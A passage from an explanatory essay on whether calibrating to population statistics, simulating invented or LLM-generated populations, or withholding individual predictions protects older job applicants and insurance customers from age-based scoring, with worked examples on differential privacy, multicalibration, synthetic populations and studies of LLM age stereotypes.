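The damage equation in the bricklayer simulation, for example, was calibrated only to aggregate data. It multiplies the load on the knee by 0.083, a number Maass and Janzen chose so that a bricklayer who never eased off would end a career with knee damage of about 0.75. They based that target on published studies. They set the rate of meniscus wear in a similar way, and neither step required any bricklayer's medical record.

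A model can't leak records that its developer never used. This is an advantage over life2vec, which learned from the records of real people.

However, Dwork and Roth (2014) warn in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that someone can combine summary statistics to uncover facts about one person. Suppose an employer reports that its ten oldest workers have an average knee-damage score of 0.40. One of them retires, and the employer reports an average of 0.38 for the other nine. The retired worker's score must have been 10 × 0.40 − 9 × 0.38 = 0.58. The same method works for large groups, because subtracting two totals that differ by one person gives that person's value.

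The risk is smaller when the figures come from a few large published studies. A model fitted only to those figures doesn't increase the risk, because no one can learn more about a participant from its parameters than from the figures themselves.

### The smoker who never joined the study

Protecting the people in a study does little for people outside it, and the applicants or customers a model scores usually weren't in the study. Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical study that shows smoking causes cancer. An insurer that knows a customer smokes may then raise that customer's premium. The study has affected the smoker, but Dwork and Roth don't consider this a leak of the smoker's information, because the effect is the same whether or not the smoker took part.

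Their definition of privacy, called differential privacy, makes this distinction exact. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ by one person's record, and let K be a procedure that adds some randomness to the results it publishes. K is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S].

If ε is 0.1, adding one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. A study can meet this standard and still find that smoking causes cancer, since that finding doesn't depend on any single participant.

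Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, tells the same story about a smoker called Mary and adds that the finding helps her, because she enters a programme to quit. A finding that knees recover more slowly with age could help bricklayers too, for instance by persuading employers to provide lifting equipment. But a 55-year-old can't change their age the way Mary can stop smoking. Insurers also usually know a customer's age, though they may not know that Mary smokes.

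### Scoring one bricklayer

The damage equation described earlier is enough to score a real person. For someone aged 30 to 80 with a body mass index of 22 and an undamaged meniscus, it reduces to

yearly damage = 0.083 × load − 0.015 × (1 − (age − 30)/50).

With a load of 0.4, a 30-year-old's knee damage grows by 0.0332 − 0.0150 = 0.018 a year, and a 55-year-old's by 0.0332 − 0.0075 = 0.026. To calculate this, an employer would need each applicant's age, height and weight and an estimate of the load, and would have to assume that the meniscus was healthy.

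An employer can produce such a score, as this calculation shows, but the score may not be accurate. The load of 0.4 is illustrative. If the hazard of each task runs from 0 to 1, a simulated bricklayer who lays blocks full time at full effort reaches a load of only about 0.32. The whole difference between the two ages comes from the recovery term, and Maass and Janzen cite no study for that term.

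Matching a population figure for the end of a career doesn't determine how damage depends on age. Suppose a developer replaced the recovery term with a constant 0.012 a year, its average over a career from age 16 to 65. The table compares the two versions at a load of 0.32, with meniscus wear left out.

| Version of the equation | Damage in a year at age 30 | Damage in a year at age 55 | Total damage by age 65 |
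|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery slows with age (as published) | 0.012 | 0.019 | 0.71 |
| Recovery is constant | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.71 |

Both versions come equally close to the target of 0.75, but one penalises the 55-year-old and the other gives both applicants the same score. The age penalty therefore depends on an assumption that the end-of-career figure can't test.

More detailed population statistics could test whether recovery slows with age. Total damage by age 40 would be about 0.26 if it does and 0.35 if recovery is constant, so the average damage among 40-year-old bricklayers would help settle the question. But better statistics would also make the equation more useful to an employer that wanted to rank applicants by age.

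### Life tables

Insurers priced individuals from population statistics long before they had predictive models. A life table gives the chance of dying within a year at each age. Statisticians estimate this chance from the number of deaths at that age and the number of people alive. With the US table used earlier, an insurer can calculate a fair premium for a 60-year-old man from his age and sex alone, about $1,130 for $100,000 of cover.

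That premium reflects an average risk of 1.13%, but few 60-year-old men have exactly that risk. Suppose 90% of them are healthy, with a risk of 0.7%, and the other 10% are ill, with a risk of 5%. The average is still 1.13%. An insurer that sells to thousands of these men at $1,130 will roughly cover its claims, as long as the healthy ones don't leave. But each healthy man pays $430 more than his own expected claims.

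A life table is also a simple trajectory model, because multiplying its yearly survival chances gives a forecast over several years. If the risk rises steadily between the ages shown earlier, about 94% of 60-year-old men and 99% of 30-year-old men will survive the next five years. An employer filling a five-year post could rank two applicants by these figures, although they are almost useless for predicting how well either man would do the job.

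An employer that hires thousands of people might also gain on average from such forecasts. But a healthy applicant whom the employer rejects gets nothing, unlike a healthy insurance customer who pays too much but still has a policy.

### When group figures mislead about individuals

A pattern across groups may not hold for the people in them. Assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy. Suppose a developer wants to know whether older workers are more likely to injure their knees, and has only the first two rows of this table.

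| | Town with mostly office work | Town with mostly building work |
|---|---|---|
| Workers over 50 | 20% | 60% |
| Injury rate, all workers | 12% | 20% |
| Injury rate, workers aged 50 or under | 13% | 23% |
| Injury rate, workers over 50 | 8% | 18% |

The last two rows show that in each town older workers have fewer injuries than younger ones, perhaps because people with bad knees have already left the heaviest jobs. Older workers look riskier when the two towns are compared because the building town has more of them and also more injuries. Its extra injuries come from the work its residents do.

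The developer could turn the town figures into individual scores. If y is the injury rate of younger workers and o the rate of older workers, and both rates are the same in the two towns, then

0.8y + 0.2o = 12%

0.4y + 0.6o = 20%.

The solution is y = 8% and o = 28%. A model with these rates matches both towns' totals exactly, but it assigns older workers 3.5 times the risk of younger ones.

Machine learning researchers call this kind of task learning from label proportions. The developer has features for each person, such as age and occupation, but knows only what proportion of each group had the outcome. The method can work well. If the injury rate for each age group had been the same in both towns, the developer could have solved the two equations for the exact rates without seeing whether any particular worker was injured. With hundreds of groups, a developer could also separate the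 effect of age from that of building work.

Fitting a model only to population statistics doesn't even guarantee that its individual scores will be inaccurate. The model can closely match the group totals whether those scores are accurate or point in the wrong direction.

### How calibrated scores can hide discrimination

Scores based on group averages can be calibrated without reflecting differences between individuals, and leaving out those differences can affect who gets a job. A developer might cite calibration to defend such scores, but it doesn't resolve this problem.

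Suppose an employer rejects anyone with more than a 25% chance of leaving within a year. In a group of 100 applicants over 55, there are 60 with a 10% chance of leaving and 40 with a 60% chance, so the group's average is 30%.

| What the model uses | Scores | Applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Each applicant's full record | 60 people at 10%, 40 people at 60% | 60 |
| Only the average for people over 55 | 100 people at 30% | 0 |

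Both sets of scores are calibrated, but using the group average rules out 60 people who would otherwise have had a chance at the job. If the employer's limit were 35%, the same average would let all 100 through, including the 40 who are likely to leave. Leaving out information harms older applicants as a group when their average is above the limit.

An employer could deliberately push older applicants' scores towards their group average by ignoring whatever distinguishes strong applicants from weak ones. Imprecise data can have the same effect by accident. In a 2023 version of their paper, Corbett-Davies, Goel and three co-authors estimated Asian patients' risk of diabetes from age, body mass index and race. With accurate data, 81% of the patients had an estimated risk above 1.5%, the threshold for screening. When the researchers trained the model on imprecise measurements of age and body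 mass index, the estimates moved towards the group average and 97% were above the threshold. The imprecise scores were still calibrated, but acting on them would have led to more unnecessary tests.

One simple, recommended check for calibration is to test statistically whether group membership still helps predict the outcome once the score is known. The score of 30% for everyone over 55 would pass, because 30% of them do leave. An auditor would also have to ask what information the model could have used but didn't.

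### Multicalibration

A stricter check is to look for errors within smaller groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposes multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated within each of a large collection of subgroups. The subgroups can overlap, and a developer can define them by combinations of features, such as being over 55 and having spent at least ten years in the last job.

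For every subgroup in the collection and every score v, the requirement is

|v − average true probability among members who score v| ≤ α,

where α is the error the developer will tolerate. Suppose the 60 applicants likely to stay in the example above are the ones who spent at least ten years in their last job. Their score is 30% and their true average is 10%, so the model fails if α is 5 percentage points. The algorithm would lower their scores, check the other subgroups and repeat until none had an error that large. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a developer can adjust an existing model in this way without making it less accurate overall.

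Their method learns from records of individual outcomes, such as whether each person in a sample left, repaid a loan or fell ill. Calibrating only to aggregate statistics avoids using these records. Insurers have claims records for each policy, but employers don't know how rejected applicants would have performed.

Even when individual data are available, multicalibration doesn't correct biased labels, and it requires subgroups large enough to measure. It also can't protect people whom the data don't distinguish from others. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecast, made a year ahead, that gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that its two sunny days were just as sunny as the other city's, but nobody could have predicted which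 days those would be.

### A COVID-19 score adjusted to published death rates

A multicalibration algorithm can use published group rates when individual outcomes aren't available. In early 2020, Clalit Health Services, which insures over half of Israel's population, wanted to know which members were most likely to die if they caught COVID-19, but it had no records of COVID-19 patients to learn from. In *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model*, Barda, Riesel and colleagues (2020) describe combining two sources.

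They first built and tested a model on about a million members' records to predict hospital treatment for severe respiratory infections or sepsis. They then adjusted the scores until the averages by age and by sex were within one percentage point of death rates reported in China, which they had corrected for differences between the two populations. The largest adjustments substantially raised older people's scores.

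Once enough Israelis had caught the disease, Barda and colleagues tested the scores on 4,179 patients, of whom 143 had died. A randomly chosen patient who died had a 94% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen survivor. A threshold of 5% flagged 15% of the patients, including 88% of those who died.

Age alone would have predicted the deaths almost as well. In the same data, people aged 70 and over were 13% of the patients and 82% of the deaths, so someone with only a published table of death rates by age could have identified most of the people who later died. Clalit used the scores to warn members at high risk and to help decide who needed a test or a hospital bed, so a high score brought an older person more care. An insurer could use the same score to charge that person more.

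The first model learned from individual records, so it was not calibrated only to population statistics. Those records let it distinguish between people of the same age and sex, while the published rates set the average score for each group.

The Chinese report gave death rates by age and by sex, but not for combinations such as older women, and the published rates don't determine the missing ones. Suppose a population has equal numbers of older men, older women, younger men and younger women. The death rate is 20% for older people, 10% for younger people, 20% for men and 10% for women. All three rows of this table match those figures.

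| Older men | Older women | Younger men | Younger women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 25% | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

An older woman's risk could be 10% or 20%, and the published figures can't show which is right. Barda and colleagues had also planned to adjust the scores for existing illnesses but dropped the idea because of doubts about the quality of the Chinese data.

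In their view, the most important limitation is that nobody can test such predictions without individual data, so a poor model could come into use at a critical time. Clalit had doctors review the scores before using them, and could check the scores against patients' records a few months later. An employer that scored applicants by expected knee damage might have to wait decades for a similar check.

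## Does simulating populations instead of real people prevent the harm?

Simulating a population protects real people while the simulation runs, because everyone in it is invented, but an employer or insurer can still apply the results to real people afterwards. Maass and Janzen simulated the careers of invented bricklayers, yet an employer or insurer could use a finding that knees wear faster with age against a real 55-year-old.

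### Building an invented population

Researchers usually build a simulated population from two kinds of data. Official statistics give totals, such as how many people are over 50 or work in offices. A smaller sample of anonymised records shows how these characteristics go together. A common method, iterative proportional fitting, scales up the sample until it matches the totals.

Suppose a town has 1,000 workers, half of them over 50. Of the 1,000, 600 work in offices and 400 on building sites. A researcher has records for only 100 of the town's workers.

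| Step | Younger, office | Younger, building | Older, office | Older, building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 40 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Scale to match the ages | 333 | 167 | 375 | 125 |
| Scale to match the occupations | 282 | 229 | 318 | 171 |
| Repeat until both match | 276 | 224 | 324 | 176 |

The finished synthetic population has the right totals, but the ten older building workers in the sample were expanded to 176. If those ten were unusually healthy, the 176 will be too. Samples contain very few of the oldest people, so *The Fragility Of Synthetic Populations Over Time* (2026) groups people into 15-year age bands, which can put a 51-year-old and a 64-year-old together.

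The researcher then gives the invented people rules to follow. *Simulating access to alcohol screening, brief intervention* (2026) describes a simulation of alcohol treatment with about 47 million invented adults in California and Texas. Each adult's yearly chance of dying depends on age, sex, race and ethnicity, and drinking.

A language model can replace some of the rules. In *GTA* (2026), a simulation of how people travel, software draws each person's characteristics from German survey data, and a language model turns them into a written description. A language model can then answer questions or make choices as that person. In either kind of simulation, the researcher reports results for groups, such as the share of people over 60 who work.

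### A Finnish model of working lives

Governments use simulated populations to test policies. *A rich life cycle model of labor supply in Finland* (Tanskanen, 2025) simulates 50,000 to 100,000 people from age 18 to 100. Every three months until they are 75, they choose whether to work, for how many hours and when to retire. Chance determines other events, such as illness and having children. A reinforcement learning program finds the choices that give each person the best balance of income and free time over a lifetime.

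Without using individual records, Tanskanen adjusted the model until it roughly reproduced Finland's official statistics, including employment, unemployment and disability rates by age and sex. Tanskanen then used it to estimate the effects of a Finnish government programme that, among other changes, cuts unemployment benefit to 80% of its initial level after eight weeks and to 75% after 34 weeks. In the simulation, employment rose by the equivalent of 57,865 full-time jobs, compared with the finance ministry's estimate of roughly 40,000.

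No real person received a score or lost a benefit in this test. Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026) also explain in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* that simulated data mostly avoid the risk of identifying someone, because they describe hypothetical people. The risk is greater when a developer creates extra records for a small group by imitating the few real ones, since the copies may resemble the originals too closely.

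### How results return to individuals

The Finnish model needs estimates of how likely job seekers are to find work, including their chances of finding full-time work within three months.

| Age | Low-income men | Middle-income men | Middle-income women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–49 | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| 55–59 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 60–64 | 10% | 15% | 20% |

Anyone can use this as a scoring table. If the 58-year-old bookkeeper has a middle income, the score is 20%. The chance of finding full-time work within a year would be 1 − 0.75⁴ = 68% for a low-income man of 40 and 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% for one of 62. An insurer selling unemployment cover could set a premium from these figures, knowing only the customer's age, sex and income group.

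Tanskanen cautions against interpreting the chances in isolation, since they apply only to people looking for work and depend on the model's other settings. They are also weak evidence of ability, because Tanskanen chose them to make the model reproduce actual employment rates, which may already reflect employers' reluctance to hire older people.

Adding occupation and health to a table makes each row a closer match to a real person. Five age bands, 100 occupations and four levels of health give 2,000 rows, so a survey of 50,000 people would average 25 per row. If the true rate in a row were 20%, the survey could easily show anything from 4% to 36% by chance.

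A simulation can include 100,000 invented people in each group, which reduces the margin of error to about a quarter of a percentage point. But the extra precision is misleading, because a simulated figure for 58-year-old bookkeepers with back trouble depends on the researcher's assumptions about them, and simulating more of them doesn't test those assumptions.

A method designed to study groups has been used on individuals before. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding estimates people's race or ethnicity from their surnames and addresses. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) recounts that researchers designed it to measure health care disparities across a population. Others later used it to find individuals who might be eligible for compensation for discrimination by car lenders. That use was meant to help people, but the same method could also be used to single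 them out for worse treatment.

### Do simulated groups resemble real ones?

Simulations based on language models may also portray members of a group as more alike than they are. In *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this using data from 2,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, a profile of each person and had it answer the survey as that person. They then divided the people into three socioeconomic groups and compared the real and simulated answers.

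Their measure, the silhouette score, shows how sharply groups differ. For each person, let d(own) be the average distance between their answers and those of others in their group, and d(other) the average distance to the answers of the nearest other group. The person's score is

(d(other) − d(own)) / the larger of the two distances.

The average score over everyone ranges from −1 to 1. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

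The simulated people scored 0.19 and the real people −0.02 on a measure of how much closer a person's answers are to their own group's than to the nearest other group's. For example, distances of 8.1 to one's own group and 10 to the nearest other group give 0.19, while distances of 10 and 9.8 give −0.02. So a real person's answers were typically about as close to another group's as to their own. The test compared socioeconomic groups, not age groups, so it doesn't show that the model would separate young and old in the same way.

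Wang and colleagues call the pattern identity essentialism, meaning the model treats a group's average tendency as a trait of every member. Their proposed remedy, LifeMem, gives each simulated person a memory of life events and a small set of model parameters trained on those events. They tested it on 100 people from a long-running British household survey, using three small language models. With Qwen3.5-9B, the gap between real and simulated diversity within groups fell from 0.35 to 0.25.

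LifeMem makes simulated people more varied by building each one from a real person's history. This weakens the safeguard that simulation provides, because the researcher is again modelling real individuals.

### Tests of simulated age groups

Studies from 2026 that tested age directly found errors in both the direction and the size of age differences. In *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026), three models answered a loneliness questionnaire in the roles of younger and older adults in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. Scores run from 3 to 9, and higher scores mean more loneliness. Real people aged 18 to 34 were lonelier than those aged 65 or over in all four countries, by 0.89 to 1.30 points. The table shows the averages for France.

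| | Aged 18–34 | Aged 65 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 5.05 | 4.06 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.34 | 3.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.43 | 5.19 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 5.09 | 6.02 |

Mistral simulated older people as lonelier than younger people in France, Italy and Poland, regardless of how the researchers introduced the questions. GPT-5.6 Terra did the same in Italy and Poland. Both models were fairly accurate about younger people but overstated loneliness among older people, which matches a common stereotype. DeepSeek ranked the two groups correctly in every country but understated loneliness in both.

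Li and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the distribution of scores in each age group without playing a member of it. GPT-5.6 Terra's estimates for France then averaged 4.95 for the young and 3.99 for the old, close to the real figures. This suggests that playing an older person can bring out a stereotype even when the model can estimate the group's scores correctly. However, the answer format also changed, so the role may not be the only cause.

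*Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models that can interpret images. The models rated the pleasantness of 900 images on a seven-point scale, both without a stated age and in the roles of young, middle-aged and older adults. The researchers compared the results with ratings by 822 people. Without a stated age, the models' ratings correlated strongly with people's average ratings (median correlation 0.89). Sixteen of the 17 models gave lower ratings on average in the role of an older adult than in the role of a young one.

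These changes were almost unrelated to how real people's ratings varied with age. After the researchers adjusted for how pleasant each image was, the correlation between the models' age differences and the real ones ranged from −0.03 to 0.09. A perfect simulation could have reached about 0.6, given the uncertainty in the human data. For 54 pleasant images with sensitive content, the models lowered their ratings by 0.85 points in the older role, while older people rated the images 0.44 points higher than younger people did. Only 41 of the raters were 60 or over, so the size of the 0.44-point difference is uncertain.

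The most relevant study for employers and insurers, *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026), concerns retirement. Researchers from the insurer AXA and two universities simulated people over 50 from France, Germany and Spain who had taken part in a European survey. They built one version of each person from seven facts, including age, sex, income and education, and another from those facts plus about 175 of the person's survey answers.

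The researchers measured the share of simulated answers that would have to change for their distribution to match that of the real answers. Over 15 questions, this share averaged 42% with the seven facts and 28% with the fuller record. One question was about how likely people were to be working full time after 63. Real answers clustered near the extremes, but the version with seven facts put most people in the middle. The correlation between its answers and those of the individuals it represented was only 0.08, compared with 0.28 for the fuller record. An employer using the version with seven facts would learn almost nothing about which applicants would retire early.

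The simulations reproduced some effects of age. In both versions, the estimated chance of reaching a specified older age fell as people grew older, as it did among the real respondents, though both versions were too optimistic. In a separate test based on American survey respondents, simulated people of the same sex and age group gave more similar answers when the model had only the seven facts. On retirement saving, a measure of similarity was 0.17 with the seven facts and 0.06 with the fuller record. Garzón and colleagues had no individual answers from real people to compare with these.

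Newer models may not simulate people more accurately. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with published studies of what people think and do about online security, including how attitudes differ by age. The models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100, and newer or larger models did not reliably score higher.

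### How an exaggerated difference becomes a hiring rule

Suppose an employer wants to predict how well applicants will learn a new accounting program. It has no past results, so it trains its prediction model on simulated workers. The simulation exaggerates the difference between age groups and makes the people within each group too similar. Applicants also take a short test that measures this ability with a typical error of 10 points.

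As in the earlier career forecasts, the prediction model combines this personal evidence with the average for the applicant's age group. The weight on the test result is

w = spread² / (spread² + error²),

where the spread is the standard deviation of ability within an age group.

| | Real workers | Simulated workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average ability, younger | 52 | 56 |
| Average ability, older | 50 | 46 |
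| Spread within each group | 10 | 5 |
| Chance that a random older worker is better than a random younger one | 44% | 8% |
| Weight on the test result | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Forecast for a younger applicant who scores 60 on the test | 56 | 56.8 |
| Forecast for an older applicant who scores 60 on the test | 55 | 48.8 |

The two applicants did equally well on the test. A model trained on real workers would forecast scores one point apart for them, but a model trained on simulated workers puts them eight points apart. The gap is larger because the simulated groups' averages are further apart, and because the simulated people within each group are so alike that the model gives less weight to the test. If the employer rejected applicants with forecasts below 50, the older applicant would be turned down because of a stereotype that appears in the software as a statistical result.

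An insurer is more likely than an employer to discover such a mistake, because claims eventually show what its customers cost. But an insurer selling a new product with few claims could rely on a simulation for years. It could also simulate how customers respond to price increases. If the language model portrayed nearly all older customers as loyal, the insurer might raise its margin on all of them, including those who compare prices every year.

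*MetaPersona* (2026) presents a tool that creates simulated populations for less than $0.50 per task, a price that would deter few employers. The paper warns against treating simulated responses as evidence about actual individuals.

### Testing a rule before using it

Testing a rule on an invented population can also reveal a problem before the rule affects anyone. Suppose an employer plans to reject applicants who have been unemployed longer than a set limit. It creates 1,000 applicants in their thirties and 1,000 aged 60 to 65, and gives them the lengths of unemployment from the Finnish model before the reform.

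| Limit | Accepted, in their thirties | Accepted, aged 60–65 | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 680 | 430 | 0.63 |
| 12 months | 890 | 680 | 0.76 |
| 18 months | 1,000 | 860 | 0.86 |

A six-month limit would reject more than half of the older group and about a third of the younger one, even though the rule doesn't mention age. The employer can raise the limit or drop the rule before any real person loses an opportunity.

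The result depends on the assumptions behind the simulation. When it uses the unemployment lengths that the model predicts after the benefit reform, the ratio for a six-month limit falls from 0.63 to 0.56, because unemployment shortens more for younger people. Tanskanen suspects that the model may exaggerate how much it shortens for them. An employer should therefore test a rule under several plausible assumptions and be wary if it passes under only one.

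An insurer can test a tariff in a similar way, for example by inventing a 45-year-old and a 72-year-old driver with the same true expected costs. If the tariff charges the older driver more, the difference must come from an error in the claims forecast or from a higher margin. This comparison wasn't possible in the audits of Italian insurers, but it is possible in a simulation because the tester sets each driver's expected costs.

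Developers can test hiring software on invented CVs. For *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools*, Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo (2025) created 1,730 of them, modelled on 1,211 CVs that volunteers donated. They note that the EU's AI Act favours synthetic data as a way to detect and correct bias without processing personal data.

Their collection would be a weak test of how a model treats someone like the bookkeeper. The researchers removed very unusual careers, such as that of a chief executive who later worked as an accounting assistant. A test without such careers can miss a penalty for moving to a less senior job, as can a test on the résumés that ChatGPT invented. The CVs also have a single age band for everyone over 50, and too many of the donors were office and technology workers.

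A simulation can't supply facts that its designer doesn't know. Cofone and colleagues illustrate this with a recruiting tool that Amazon tried to develop. It learned from past résumés, mostly men's, to mark women down. Amazon might have added simulated résumés of successful women, but it would first have needed to know which backgrounds lead women to succeed in the job. An employer that has hired few people over 55 would have the same problem simulating successful older applicants.

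Records of real applicants can reveal patterns that the designer of a simulation might not think to include. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* found that, in the pymetrics data described earlier, 26% of Black applicants' applications went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on Black applicants under US standards. That figure depends partly on who applies for which jobs, and a simulation would have to make assumptions about that.

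Even those records show whom the software recommended but not who would have done the job well. In the unemployment example, a six-month limit would reject 570 of the 1,000 applicants aged 60 to 65. An employer would have to hire some people like them to find out how many would be good employees.

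## Does withholding individual predictions prevent the harm?

Withholding individual predictions stops people who would have used a ready-made tool, but not an employer or insurer that can build its own model. It also makes a model harder to check for age bias, because auditors need the same predictions.

People often describe four different measures as withholding individual predictions. A developer can leave the prediction function out of released code, keep the model's weights private, keep the data in a secure setting, or forbid individual predictions in a licence or terms of access. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who has them and the code can run the model.

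### What four research projects withhold

Life2vec, LifeSentence and LifeMem, described earlier, learn from the records of real people. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) instead simulates 1,052 people in the United States. A language model receives a participant's interview transcript and survey answers, then responds to new questions as that person. The project's code page, *genagents*, describes two planned levels of access. Researchers would be able to see group results on a fixed set of tasks, and could apply to see individual agents' responses on open tasks, subject to an ethical review.

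| Project | Code | Trained model or simulated people | Stated limit on individual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeMem | Public | Withholds the parts trained on single respondents | No consequential decisions about a person |
| life2vec | Public | Stored at Statistics Denmark | No automated decisions about individuals, no profiling |
| LifeSentence | Public | No stated terms | Fairness audit and uncertainty estimates needed first |
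| 1,000-person agents | Public | Individual agents only after review | Depends on the review |

The public can't download life2vec. In December 2023 the Social Complexity Lab said it was looking for ways to share the model with more researchers. Researchers can apply for the weights through Statistics Denmark, under the rules of its research scheme. The model card in the supplement to *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* rules out a public release, use by government or private institutions, and judgments about specific individuals.

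### Whom each measure stops

Leaving out a prediction function stops someone who can't program or won't spend the time. Maass and Janzen offer no such function for their bricklayers, but they print the damage equation, and scoring a 55-year-old with it took one line of arithmetic. If a developer releases a neural network's weights without the function, a programmer can usually write it quickly.

Withholding the weights only stops people who lack the data to train a similar model, because the published code shows anyone with the data how to train one. Life2vec's first author also offers a simplified version, *life2vec-light* by carlomarxdk, which contains the core of the model and some dummy data. According to its introduction, users can "easily extend it" for their own purposes.

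Weights are usually withheld to protect the people in the training data. A model can memorise parts of its training records, which someone with the weights may be able to extract. Wang and colleagues therefore don't release the parameters that LifeMem trains on each respondent. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) addresses the same problem for models that researchers want to take out of secure settings. These measures don't protect job applicants who were not in the training data.

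In the project by Park and colleagues, the interviews contain the personal information, so the researchers have to protect the interviews. Keeping the language model's weights private would not protect the participants.

A secure setting stops outsiders from copying records. Statistics Denmark lets approved users analyse data on its computers through a remote connection. *Improving access to microdata for researchers* (2025) counts more than 500 authorised institutions and 4,000 active users. Most are researchers, but some work for consultancies and companies. Users can look at individual records, which carry codes in place of names. Statistics Denmark's *Rules for working with microdata* forbid them to try to identify anyone, including themselves, or to copy anything from the screen.

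An approved user can therefore run a model on individual records inside the system but can't attach the results to a named applicant. The bigger problem is that a user could export a simple model. Statistics Denmark's *Rules on transfer of analysis results* permit only certain types of file, such as spreadsheets, text and program code. The list includes no standard format for the weights of a large neural network. But a formula with 20 coefficients fits in a small table, which a user could export as an ordinary research result. An employer could then use the formula to score applicants, as with the Finnish job-finding rates in the previous section.

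For LifeSentence, Liu and colleagues downloaded an open language model and trained and ran it entirely on university computers, so no survey records went to an outside company. The German institute that runs the survey gives access to the records only for scientific purposes. These measures protect the survey's respondents, but they don't prevent an employer from downloading the same language model and training it on staff records.

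Terms of use stop people who respect them or fear a penalty. According to *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Danish rules forbid using a model like life2vec for automated decisions about individuals, for profiling, or to recover records it has memorised. They allow group statistics from the model for research and policy. Statistics Denmark can enforce these rules because it controls access to the data and can impose sanctions. Wang and colleagues have much less power over someone who downloads LifeMem's code. They say nobody should use the simulated people to make consequential decisions about a person, but mention no penalty.

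### How a group average can reveal one person

A service that reports only group results can still reveal individual ones, through the same kind of subtraction as in the earlier example of the retired worker. Suppose an employer's health contractor scores workers' knee damage from 0 to 1 and tells managers only the averages. A manager asks about all 12 people in a workshop and gets 0.30. The manager then asks about the 11 who are under 60 and gets 0.28. The remaining worker's score must be

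12 × 0.30 − 11 × 0.28 = 3.60 − 3.08 = 0.52.

The manager needs no access to the model or the records, only the two averages and the knowledge of who is in each group.

Published tables have the same weakness. Statistics Denmark's *Rules for data safety under the microdata scheme* (2022) gives the example of an industry with a turnover of 100 million kroner and two sectors, one of which has a turnover of 30 million. Hiding the other sector's figure doesn't protect it, since anyone can subtract 30 from 100. The guide recommends hiding both figures or merging categories.

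Users who can supply their own groups don't need to subtract. An employer could enter 12 copies of the 58-year-old bookkeeper's application and ask for the average score, which would be the bookkeeper's own. A group-only service protects individuals only if its operator controls who is in the groups. The 1,000-person project plans to limit its open level of access to fixed tasks, which would also prevent users from inventing questions to single someone out.

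### Minimum group sizes and added noise

One defence is to refuse to report on small groups. Statistics Denmark requires at least three people in each cell of a table, and five for some registers. Such a limit alone wouldn't have protected the worker in the example, because groups of 12 and 11 would both pass a minimum of ten and still differ by one person. The Danish rules therefore also forbid releasing figures from which someone could work out a hidden value.

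Minimum group sizes can hide age discrimination, because there are often few applicants in the oldest group. Suppose six applicants over 60 have an average score of 40, 30 applicants in their fifties average 58, and younger applicants average 60. If the minimum is ten, the operator has to combine the two older groups, whose joint average is 55. The 20-point gap for applicants over 60 then appears as a five-point gap for applicants over 50.

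Another defence is to add random noise to each answer. If every value lies between 0 and 1, changing one person's value can move the average of n people by at most 1/n. A common method is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is sharply peaked at zero, with a scale of 1/(nε). Here ε measures privacy loss in differential privacy, introduced earlier, and a smaller ε means more noise. The table shows the average size of the error when ε is 1.

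| People in the group | Average error in the reported average |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |

With this noise, the manager's subtraction fails. Multiplying the averages by 12 and 11 also multiplies their errors, so the estimate of the worker's score has a standard deviation of 2, on a scale of only 0 to 1. But if the manager could ask each question 100 times and get fresh noise each time, averaging the answers would cut the standard deviation to 0.2. The operator therefore has to limit the number of questions or give the same noisy answer each time a question is repeated.

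The noise reduces accuracy slightly for a group of 1,000 and greatly for a group of 12. If an employer had 12 applicants over 60 and their average score was 0.05 below everyone else's, an auditor could easily miss the gap because the typical error would be larger than 0.05. Using less noise would make the gap easier to see but would also make each applicant's score easier to recover.

Both defences protect only the people in the group, not the next 58-year-old applicant whom an employer judges by the group's average.

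### Employers and insurers with their own data

The main objection to all these measures is that they restrict the wrong people. A researcher's decision to withhold a model doesn't stop an employer from building one with its own staff records, or an insurer from building one with its own claims. Life2vec co-author Sune Lehmann says in Northeastern University's *A new AI model can predict human lifespan, researchers say* that large technology companies have probably been building such models for years. *Artificial intelligence can predict events in people's lives* (Brixen, 2023) quotes Lehmann as saying that these companies already use similar methods to profile people and influence their behaviour. Lehmann gives no example of an employer or insurer that forecasts careers or deaths in this way, so these remarks show that the practice is plausible but not that it is common.

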